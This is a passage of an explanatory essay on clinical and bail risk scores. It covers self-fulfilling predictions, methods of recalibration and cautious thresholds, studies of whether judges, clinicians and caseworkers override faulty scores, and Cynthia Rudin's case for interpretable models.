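Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75, because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models could have a stable or rising AUC even with treatment effects of ordinary size. They also found that a model's AUC could fall when the model helps patients, so a hospital judging it by AUC might withdraw a useful model.

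Calibration is more informative here. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the simple setting they study, a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction has not affected outcomes. Either doctors treat the same patients as before, or they have changed treatment only for patients whose outcomes don't depend on it.

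A model can be well calibrated after its introduction and still do harm if it was wrong beforehand. If the model had given patients with fast-growing tumours a 20% chance from the start, it would have been too pessimistic while the hospital was treating them, but accurate once the hospital stopped. The same problem arises if the hospital notices the error in the original model and recalibrates it from 40% to 20%. The new score is perfectly calibrated, but the patients still don't get the treatment that would help them.

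*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how this could happen with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. If a model predicts that patients with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant have less than a 10% chance of survival, doctors may stop offering them ECMO, and fewer of them will survive. Even if ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital will have no records of such patients on ECMO for the model to learn from.

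Sometimes the prediction doesn't change the outcome, as when a patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment but would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* still calls this self-fulfilling, because the death seems to confirm the prediction whether or not it was right, so doctors can't learn from it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. This would help, but such patients may be unusual in ways the records don't show.

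Where the data allow, it is better to predict what would happen to each patient with and without the treatment. The hospital would then have seen that radiotherapy doubled the survival of patients with fast-growing tumours. Few courts or hospitals have the data such models need. As van Amsterdam and colleagues note, the data must come from large, detailed randomised trials or from records that include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

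### Four ways to recalibrate a score

If reliable outcomes are available, a statistician can correct a score in several ways. The simplest is to add a constant to the log-odds of every prediction, called shifting the intercept. It needs the least data because there is only one number to estimate. A shift of −0.7 roughly halves the odds. For a person with a predicted risk of 20%, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.124, which is a risk of 11%.

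This corrects the average but not the spread. Correcting the spread as well means multiplying the log-odds by a second number, the slope. The table shows the effect of a shift of −0.7, alone and combined with a slope of 0.63.

| Original prediction | After the shift | After the shift and slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 11% |
| 20% | 11% | 17% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 80% | 67% | 54% |

If the original predictions were too extreme as well as too high, shifting the intercept alone could make the lowest ones worse. Here it would halve a prediction of 10% that should have gone up slightly. Swaminathan and colleagues describe two dementia models that still underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones after researchers refitted the intercept. The models came from a younger population, and the relationship between dementia and predictors such as weight and cholesterol changes with age.

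Adjusting the intercept and slope can't fix a score that is right at both ends and wrong in the middle. For that, statisticians use flexible recalibration methods such as isotonic regression, which fit a curve to the observed event rates and replace each prediction with the rate on the curve. These methods need enough people at every level of risk, or the curve will follow the noise in the data.

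All three of these methods give people with the same original score the same corrected score. Errors that differ between women and men therefore need a separate correction for each group, or multicalibration. The methods also keep the scores in the same order, apart from ties, as long as the slope is positive.

Refitting, the most thorough method, re-estimates the weight of every predictor, as researchers did in Innsbruck. It can change the order of the scores and correct for a predictor that works differently in the new place. But it needs a large sample, and with a small one it may replace the old errors with overfitting. It also keeps the same predictors, so it can't use anything the original developers left out.

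Simple corrections often achieve most of the possible improvement. Gulati and colleagues found that correcting the intercept and slope of the heart models they tested reduced harm almost as much as refitting did. *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* tested an American score for high blood pressure on 17,852 people in HUNT, a Norwegian health study. The score overestimated risk, and its net benefit was negative at higher predictions. After a simple recalibration, its decision curve was close to those of the best new models built on HUNT data.

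All four methods fit the score to the recorded outcomes, so they can't correct a problem with the outcomes themselves. Recalibrating a bail score on released defendants would make it more accurate for the kind of people judges already release.

### Finding the cause first

Van Calster and colleagues recommend considering an update whenever a score is poorly calibrated in a new setting. Swaminathan and colleagues call this advice an example of reflexive recalibration. They think researchers should find out why the score is wrong before adjusting it.

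They imagine a score that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. It works at Hospital A but is miscalibrated at Hospital B because the two hospitals examine tumours differently. Researchers at Hospital B publish a recalibrated version. If Hospital B's method is unusual, the original score will be better almost everywhere else. If both methods are common, each hospital should use the version that matches its own method. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's method, the original score will soon be the right one there too. The calibration results would look the same in all three cases.

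They also doubt that every institution can recalibrate its own score. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, but many of these units have fewer than five beds, and few could collect enough data. Recalibrating by region requires deciding what counts as a region, and London may differ more from the north-east of England than from Paris. An explanation of why a score is wrong is easier to transfer. Once researchers know that clinics record only striking family histories, they can apply that knowledge to any clinic that does the same, without testing the score again in each one.

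A practical objection to this advice is that finding a cause takes expertise and time, and meanwhile a hospital whose score predicts twice the actual risk may be overtreating patients every week. Swaminathan and colleagues accept that a partial explanation can be enough, and that recalibration is often the right response once researchers have looked for an explanation. A temporary shift of the intercept seems reasonable if the error is large and the outcome data are reliable. But the hospital should first check whether doctors have been acting on the score, because if they have, successful treatment may explain a low event rate.

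The cause also matters in New Mexico, where defendants in the First District miss more hearings than defendants with the same bail score in the Thirteenth. If this is because the First District's cases last longer and have more hearings to miss, raising its scores would be correct for as long as its cases stay slow. If it is because the Thirteenth District supervises defendants more closely, lowering their scores could lead judges to end the supervision that keeps them coming to court.

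### Choosing a threshold for a score that may be wrong

An institution that knows roughly how large a score's errors could be, but not their direction, can't tell how to recalibrate the score. Rothblum and Yona propose leaving the score alone and changing the threshold. They choose the threshold whose worst possible regret is smallest across every population and every score whose errors stay within the stated limit. Regret is the net benefit the institution loses by using a threshold other than the one that would have been best in hindsight.

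Call the ordinary threshold t, and suppose that no prediction differs from the real event rate by more than α. The threshold to apply is then:

| Ordinary threshold | Threshold to apply |
|---|---|
| t up to α/2 | 0 (treat everyone) |
| t from α/2 to α | 2t − α |
| t from α to 1 − α | t (no change) |
| t from 1 − α to 1 − α/2 | 2t − (1 − α) |
| t from 1 − α/2 | 1 (treat no one) |

Rothblum and Yona illustrate the problem with a treatment threshold of 5% and patients whose predicted risk is 4%. If the prediction is right, doctors shouldn't treat them. But at this threshold, missing a patient who will have the event is 19 times as bad as treating one who will not, so doctors might want to treat them anyway to be safe. The next table shows the worst case for each choice. When doctors make the wrong choice, the loss is the distance between the real risk and the 5% threshold, in percentage points.

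| Largest possible error | Real risk could be | Worst loss from treating | Worst loss from not treating | Threshold to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1% to 7% | 4 | 2 | 5% |
| 5 points | 0% to 9% | 5 | 4 | 5% |
| 6 points | 0% to 10% | 5 | 5 | 4% |
| 8 points | 0% to 12% | 5 | 7 | 2% |
| 10 points | 0% to 14% | 5 | 9 | 0% |

The threshold starts to fall when the possible error exceeds 5 points, and patients at 4% get the treatment only when it exceeds 6. Because a risk can't be lower than zero, the loss from treating someone unnecessarily can't exceed 5 points here, while the loss from failing to treat keeps growing with the possible error. Away from 0% and 100%, the possible errors in each direction balance, and the ordinary threshold is still the best choice. With errors of up to 5 points, for instance, any threshold from 5% to 95% stays where it is. Caution therefore justifies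 treating the patients at 4% only if their score could be off by more than the 4 points it predicts.

Rothblum and Yona also give a formula for a limit on the average error rather than the largest error. The threshold then moves faster as the error grows, because a small average error could include large errors for a few people. An average error of 5.2 points lowers a 5% threshold to about 1%.

The researchers tested the method on their brain injury data, in which 23% of patients had died within six months. For a model that was already well calibrated, the average-error formula slightly improved decisions. The largest-error formula often made them worse, because one badly estimated group of high-risk patients made the whole score look unreliable. When the researchers trained models on a small part of the data, cautious thresholds reduced the harm. With more training data, assuming a large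 error removed much of the score's benefit.

For the patients who had been short of oxygen, assuming an average error of 20 points removed nearly all of the harm that the model did. But with that assumption, the formula means treating almost everyone at ordinary thresholds below about 17%, and no one at thresholds above about 83%. At those thresholds it removes the harm by ignoring the score, which may be the right decision but is close to withdrawing the score for those patients. The method also depends on someone choosing a sensible value for the error in advance, which is hardest for a group missing from the original data.

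### When to stop using a score

*Research inefficiencies in external validation studies* points out that when researchers declare a score unusable, doctors may have nothing to use until someone builds a new one, often by repeating the whole development process. If the score ranks people well and recent outcomes are available, recalibrating it usually takes less work than replacing it. A fall in AUC alone is a poor reason to withdraw a score, because effective treatment can lower it.

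A hospital has a much stronger case for withdrawing a score if, even after correction, the score does worse at the threshold in use than treating everyone or treating no one. The hospital can stop using the score for one decision or one group of patients and keep it for others. It should also stop if it has good reason to think the score is badly wrong but has too few outcomes to estimate even a shift in the intercept.

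Scores that predict the wrong outcome, or rely on records with missing outcomes, are harder to correct because the available records can't be used to test whether a correction has worked. Software that predicts cost needs a new model that predicts illness. A court that uses a bail score could stop treating a high score as a reason for detention and release more high-scoring defendants, with reminders and supervision. Their outcomes would begin to fill the gap in the records. Some of them would miss court or commit crimes that detention would have prevented, so the court should start with the defendants whose release could do the least harm.

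## Do judges, doctors and caseworkers catch a wrong score?

Having a person make the final decision protects people from faulty risk scores only if that person tends to reject the wrong scores and keep the right ones. Institutions often point to this safeguard in response to worries about faulty scores, since a judge can release a defendant who has a high score and a doctor can ignore an alert. In a few cases, researchers have known which scores were wrong and could check whether the people using them made this distinction.

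### A faulty score in Allegheny County

Workers on the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. For each child in a report, it predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home and whether someone will report the child again. It turns both predictions into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool marks the investigation as mandatory, though a worker can still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

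The county later discovered that the tool had been reading some records as zeros, so some of the scores on workers' screens were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers saw and did. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and around 30% of the rest. They were less likely to investigate cases marked as mandatory by mistake, but they still investigated 57% of them, compared with 66% of all cases marked as mandatory.

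The workers' choices look sensible in hindsight. When they investigated cases in the 11 to 15 band whose scores were too low, the county opened a child welfare case more than half the time, compared with 15% for the others in the band.

The study shows that a wrong score on the screen didn't override everything else the workers knew. It doesn't prove that they noticed any errors. They had heard the call and could look up the correct records in the county's database, so a worker who never looked at the score would also have investigated more of the families whose true scores were high, as workers did before the tool existed. Workers may also ignore many scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores and paid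 attention to extreme ones.

Two years later, the same three researchers reanalysed the Allegheny data in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). They warn that the fault did not affect families at random, so those with wrong scores may have differed from other families in ways that workers could see. They again found that workers avoided missing high-risk cases when the score was too low. The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker, because only 41 cases were mistakenly given a mandatory flag. Workers seemed more likely to investigate these than similar cases without a flag, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services for the family. This could be chance, but it's what one would expect if workers sometimes gave in to a flag that took extra effort to reject.

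Overrides also narrowed the racial gap in investigation rates. If the county had investigated only the highest-scoring cases, it would have investigated 66% of those involving Black children and 51% of the others. With workers deciding, the figures were 62% and 53%.

Allegheny was in one respect an easy test, because the tool had wrong data about particular families and caseworkers could find the right data in a few clicks. A score can be miscalibrated even when the data about everyone are correct. If it gives a 20% risk to people whose real risk is 12%, nothing in any one person's file will reveal the mistake.

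### Clinicians with a biased model

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in which clinicians did much worse. The researchers gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants real cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. In some cases the clinicians also saw an AI model's predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, including one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

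Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of the X-ray that most affected the model's prediction. For the age-biased model, the heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. American regulators had hoped explanations would help clinicians spot this kind of flaw.

| Help from the model | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
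| Ordinary model | 75.9% |
| Ordinary model with heatmaps | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Heatmaps recovered about 2 of those points, but the study was too small to rule out chance, and the true effect could be anything from a slight further loss to a gain of 7 points. Another experiment also found little benefit from image explanations, this time with a helpful model. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans improved their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image mattered. The second improvement was not statistically significant.

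Bad predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as good ones raised it. On these figures, if a model without heatmaps worked like the ordinary one for four in five patients and like a biased one for the rest, clinicians using it would be about as accurate on average as they were with no model. The patients who got the biased predictions would be much worse off.

These clinicians, like the hotline workers, had learned their jobs without a model and had plenty of other information, but neither is enough to ensure that people catch a wrong score. The diagnoses were hard. Clinicians working alone got more than a quarter of them wrong, and someone unsure of the answer has little reason to contradict a confident prediction. The experiment used written cases, and clinicians might be more careful or more rushed with a real patient.

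### How often judges depart from recommendations

Judges don't always follow the score. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city where an algorithm recommends release or detention. It recommended detention for about 16% of defendants, but 54% of them went free. Of the defendants it recommended releasing, 12% stayed in jail. Because the algorithm recommended release far more often than detention, harsh departures slightly outnumbered lenient ones, by roughly 10 to 9 in every 100 cases. Some of the harsh departures may not have been intended, because the study counts a defendant as detained if the judge set bail that the defendant didn't pay.

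Defendants who went free despite a recommendation to detain them tended to have fewer previous arrests than others the algorithm recommended detaining, and more often faced drug or traffic charges. Defendants who stayed in jail despite a recommendation to release them were more likely to be homeless, to have no telephone number on file, to live out of state and to be non-white. In Kentucky, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

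Angelova and colleagues tested whether these overrides improved on the algorithm. They compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the algorithm would release the 80% with the lowest scores. To estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, the researchers used the results of judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores. They could do this because the court assigns judges more or less by chance.

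On average, the judges' overrides of the algorithm added 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, to the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random ones.

This is strong evidence against trusting the typical judge's override, at least if the aim is to prevent misconduct, which is the only aim the law in that city allows. But comparing judges with an algorithm at the same release rate tests how well each ranks defendants, not whether judges would notice if every score were ten points too high.

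### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which New Mexico also uses. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court officials saw the PSA's scores and recommendation in a random half of bail hearings. A clerk gave each case a number as it arrived. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that nobody else knew the upcoming numbers, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either half.

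The officials moved modestly towards the recommendations. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity. Without the PSA, 58% of them went home without paying anything, compared with 45% with it. Most of the difference came from greater use of cash bail of $500 or less.

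These changes had no detectable effect on the outcomes the trial measured. The share of defendants accused of new crimes was 28% with the PSA and 27% without it. Missed hearings, violent crime, days in jail and racial disparities didn't differ significantly either. Griffin and colleagues conclude that the PSA did no harm, though more of the people who scored 5 had to find money for bail.

They offer two tentative explanations. One is that bail decisions have little effect on what defendants do, since they estimate that the decisions would change the behavior of only about 5% of defendants. The other is that the PSA didn't separate risky defendants from safe ones well in Dane County, where defendants with different scores missed hearings at surprisingly similar rates. If that's right, officials gave some weight to a score that contained little information about risk, and there is no sign that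 they noticed.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data.

| Decision compared with the PSA's recommendation | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

When the judge saw the PSA, about one more decision in 18 matched its recommendation, but the judge's decisions became no more accurate. Always following the PSA's recommendation would have been worse than letting the judge decide, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble. That result partly depends on treating a needless bail order and a missed failure as equally bad. When few defendants fail, this favours the more lenient decision-maker, who here was the judge. The early data also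 come from a single judge, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out, and that judge may have been unusually good.

### How an override can spoil a good score

Suppose a hospital treats patients whose risk is at least 30%, and 100 patients have a score of 20%, which is correct on average. Under the hospital's rule none of them would be treated, but a doctor decides to treat 20. At this threshold a false positive counts three-sevenths as much as a true positive, so whether this helps depends on which patients the doctor picks.

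| The 20 patients the doctor treats | Have the event | Don't have it | Gain or loss, in true positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No riskier than the other 80 | 4 | 16 | −2.9 |
| Slightly riskier (25%) | 5 | 15 | −1.4 |
| Much riskier (50%) | 10 | 10 | +5.7 |

In the second row, the doctor has noticed something the score missed, but the override still does harm. Overriding helps only if the doctor picks out people whose real risk is on the other side of the threshold from their score. A doctor can easily get this wrong by counting something twice, for example by treating a patient because she is old when the score already includes her age.

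If the 20% score were wrong and the 100 patients really had a 35% risk, even a doctor picking at random would do some good. But the doctor sees 20% whether or not the score is right.

In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But right advice was three times as common, so they rejected more right advice than wrong advice overall. They made the right decision 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had always followed the advice.

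### Does it help to state the uncertainty?

Severson and colleagues suggest showing judges probabilities and their uncertainty. This would make PSA scores easier to read, but it is more doubtful that it would help judges decide when to reject a score.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, splitting the advice into parts and adding explanations raised the share of correct decisions from 62% to 67%. Decisions improved because people followed the advice more often. They got no better at telling good advice from bad, so the same changes could do harm if the advice were usually wrong.

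*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tested explanations of why an AI system was uncertain. The explanations didn't change how confident people were in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the system. People felt a little more confident when the system's certainty was high, which is useful only if that certainty is calibrated and otherwise misleads them.

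Two recent reviews of earlier experiments are no more encouraging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research where people accepted fewer answers when the wording was hedged, but were no more accurate. In another experiment, the cases that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for people, so when they were warned that its confidence was low, they had nothing better to rely on. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that access to sources may help people identify a language model's wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when they give the answer little support. Making people stop and think may reduce over-reliance, but it takes more effort.

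A general warning that a score may be wrong, like hedging, seems likely to make people trust both accurate and inaccurate scores less. With a specific warning, such as "this score is about ten points too high for women", a judge would at least know which way to adjust. But a court that knows this much could correct the score instead of issuing a warning.

### What a useful override needs

To catch a wrong score, a person has to know something relevant that the score leaves out. In the mid-Atlantic city, the best judges and the others used the information in the algorithm in much the same way, but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the best judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the others said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The best judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

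Using such information takes time. Hotline workers could look through a family's records before deciding, but bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally decided from a written report before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complicated tasks made people rely more on automated advice.

People also need to be able to disagree with a score without being punished for it. A judge who releases someone against a recommendation will be blamed if that person commits a violent crime, but nobody blames a judge for jailing someone who would have been harmless. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They went back to normal soon afterwards,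 and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

Recommendations can also make judges more lenient. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that in Kentucky a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same, so the judges weren't simply learning more about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that judges face less serious consequences for a mistaken decision when the algorithm recommended it.

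Feedback is the hardest thing to provide. Judges never find out what the people they detained would have done, and the failures they do hear about can mislead them. In the mid-Atlantic city, the less skilled judges became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after another defendant from one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent offence.

Even a judge who learned the outcome of every case would be very slow to notice a miscalibrated score. Suppose a score gives 50 defendants a 20% risk of missing court, and their real risk is 30%. On average, 15 of them will miss court instead of 10. But if the score were correct, 15 or more would still miss court about 6% of the time, so a judge who remembered all 50 outcomes couldn't be sure the score was wrong. A court that pools the records of all its judges can find the same error easily.

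## Would interpretable models prevent the harm, as Cynthia Rudin argues?

Judges and doctors might find it easier to catch a wrong score if they could see how the model produced it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that institutions should not use a black-box model for a serious decision when an interpretable one would perform as well. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules, so that people can follow how it reaches its output.

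Rudin mainly objects to the popular compromise of keeping a black box and adding a second model to explain it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, a companion paper from 2019, says that black boxes are for low-stakes tasks such as online advertising, and that it is unclear whether serious decisions ever need one.

### The case against explained black boxes

People accept black boxes because they expect complicated models to be more accurate. Rudin says this is often untrue when the data come in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%. Her team gained much more by interpreting the results, which exposed problems in the data they could fix. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest and told entrants to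 build a black box and explain it. An interpretable model that Rudin helped to build won a prize, and she reports that the interpretable entries performed as well as the others.

She also offers a hypothesis about why good interpretable models should be common. Many different models usually fit a limited amount of data almost equally well. If this collection, which she calls the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. She also sees the variety as an advantage, because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them. But as the earlier example of models based on age and sex showed, equally good models can disagree about whom to detain, so the expert's choice can affect whether some defendants are detained.

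Rudin objects that explanations of a black-box model can't be completely faithful, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and the user doesn't know which ones. An explanation can also match the outputs while misdescribing how the model produces them. ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal record, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If scores fall steeply with age among the young, and Black defendants are younger on average, a linear model will show some of the effect of age as an effect of race.

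Some explanations leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two heatmaps for a photograph of a husky, and the one showing the evidence for a husky looks almost the same as the one showing the evidence for a flute. Her doubts are consistent with the experiment in which heatmaps barely helped clinicians who were using a biased model.

An opaque score is also hard to combine with facts it leaves out. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current charge is, so judges have to allow for that themselves. Rudin suspects many don't know this.

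Her last point is that a model with more inputs leaves more room for data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If staff get each one wrong 1% of the time, independently, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130). With three inputs, only 3% would. This comparison slightly overstates the short form's advantage, because one mistake among 130 may hardly change the score, while a wrong age in a three-input model can reverse the prediction. But Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS have sometimes decided whether a defendant got bail.

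### What this has to do with calibration

Calibration is not Rudin's main subject. When she calls two models equally accurate, she usually means that they make about the same number of correct yes-or-no predictions. Two such models can still produce very different risk estimates.

Her point about data entry does bear on calibration. If staff make more mistakes than there were in the records used to build a score, some people's scores will be too high and others' too low. The highest and lowest scores will then include people who are there by mistake, which makes the predictions too extreme. Her point about outside facts matters too. A judge who can't see what a score includes may count the same fact twice or leave it out, so the final judgement can be badly calibrated even when the score is well calibrated.

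### A rule list and a point score

Rudin's best-known evidence is a model that fits in a few lines. An algorithm called CORELS produced it from the Broward County data that ProPublica had used to study COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, its true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS. This agrees with Dressel and Farid's finding that age and past arrests predict about as well as COMPAS does.

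The comparison shows that Broward County gained little accuracy from a secret tool with 130 inputs. It is a poor test of whether complexity helps, though, because Rudin says COMPAS is not a machine learning model. Experts designed it, and its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if the company published it. Other research she cites offers better support, because it found that interpretable methods predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine learning across several definitions of reoffending.

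CORELS predicts only yes or no. It searches for the rule list that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, a new rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Because CORELS counts false positives and false negatives equally, it in effect uses a threshold of 50%. A court with a different threshold would need a different list. The court could instead record the arrest rate among the people each rule covers and use those rates as risk scores.

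Because the list is open, anyone can see that it flags every man aged 18 to 20, even those with no record, and can object.

RiskSLIM, another algorithm that Rudin describes, does produce probabilities. Its model for predicting arrest within three years of release from prison adds one point for being aged 18 to 24, one for a previous arrest under a local ordinance, and up to two for the number of previous arrests. It subtracts one point for being 40 or over.

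| Total points | Stated risk of arrest |
|---|---|
| −1 | 11.9% |
| 0 | 26.9% |
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 95.3% |

These percentages come from a formula in which the log-odds of arrest equal the points minus 1, so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

RiskSLIM chooses the points by minimising logistic loss, with a penalty for each item on the list. The logistic loss for one person is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. On average it is lowest when the stated risk equals the real rate. In a group where half the people are arrested, for example, the average loss is 0.69 for a prediction of 50% and 0.81 for a prediction of 73.1%. Minimising this loss therefore pulls predictions towards the observed rates, and CORELS has no equivalent. But this applies only to the data used to fit the model, and the match is only as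 close as whole-number points allow. Nobody can tell from the table whether 73.1% is the right figure for prisoners in another state or decade.

The table does help a parole board combine the score with other facts. A 20-year-old might have two points, one for his age and one for his arrests. The board can see that his age has already raised his stated risk from 50% to 73%, so it shouldn't count his youth against him again. It can also see that the score leaves out a job offer. But the table doesn't show how much a job offer should lower the risk, so the board still has to guess.

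Rudin's other main example is an air quality model whose output Google displayed during the 2018 California wildfires. The secret model, made by BreezoMeter, rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while other models rated it dangerous and people reported ash on their cars. The Environmental Protection Agency's free index would have been reliable. Rudin says that outsiders will never learn why the secret model failed, but nobody knows whether an open model built on the same data would have done better. The best protection was that people could compare the prediction with the ash they saw and with other measurements.

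### Her two proposals

Rudin proposes that the law forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Companies would then find it harder to profit from secret formulas, so she suggests paying the developers of interpretable models a lump sum and releasing the models to the public. She accepts that applying the rule too broadly could drive companies away from useful work.

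Rudin's weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Developers would have to try those methods, and buyers could judge whether the extra accuracy was worth the loss of transparency. This proposal seems easier to defend, since it bans nothing. Under either proposal, the comparison would have to cover calibration as well as AUCs and error rates.

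One of Rudin's reasons for urgency is out of date. She wrote that California had just replaced cash bail with decisions by algorithm, and wondered whether its courts would use COMPAS. Voters rejected that law in 2020.

Companies sometimes defend secrecy by saying that people would game a published formula. Rudin answers that if people can game a score, it probably measures the wrong things. A good credit score should rise only when someone does something that makes them more creditworthy. Her argument is persuasive for bail scores, because a defendant can't change his age or his past arrests.

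### Open formulas that were wrong

Framingham, the PSA and PATTERN all have formulas that anyone can read. Framingham still overestimated British patients' risk, people with the same PSA score missed hearings at different rates in two New Mexico districts, and people with the same PATTERN score were rearrested at different rates in different racial groups. A formula determines how inputs become a score, but calibration also depends on how often the event happens among people with that score, which can change while the formula stays the same.

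Researchers can test a score's calibration without seeing its formula. Corbett-Davies and Goel compared scores from COMPAS, whose formula is secret, with later arrests and found that it overstated women's risk relative to men's. Scores can also be corrected without knowing how the model works. According to *CalArena* (2026), a comparison of recalibration methods, these methods use only a model's predictions, so they work on any black box. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) warns against reading its models' raw outputs as risks. It uses isotonic regression to correct one opaque model, with almost no change in the model's ability to rank trials.

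Openness is much more useful for finding out why a score is wrong. The reviewers who found PATTERN's misprinted points had the correct scoring rules to compare them with. A doctor who could read the first Epic sepsis model would have seen that it used antibiotic orders, and could have guessed that it would flag patients already under treatment. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable", which appears on images from portable machines. Such a network may do well in testing and fail when a hospital buys new equipment. She thinks people would have noticed the problem with an interpretable model, and concedes that they would also have noticed it with a black box that came with explanations.

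So publishing a formula would have prevented few of the calibration errors described so far, although it would have made some easier to trace. Access to scores and outcomes matters more for detecting them, so a court could check calibration better with a company's test data alone than with its formula alone.

### Do people notice a transparent model's mistakes?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the common hope that users of transparent models will see when to reject them. In four experiments with 3,800 people, they asked participants to predict the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but the model used two facts about each apartment for some participants and eight for others. Half also saw how much the model added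 for each fact.

People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box. They would have done better to follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were.

The models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so their prediction for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was much too high. Surprisingly, people who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the price less than people who saw a black box. The result held in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to ordinary American levels.

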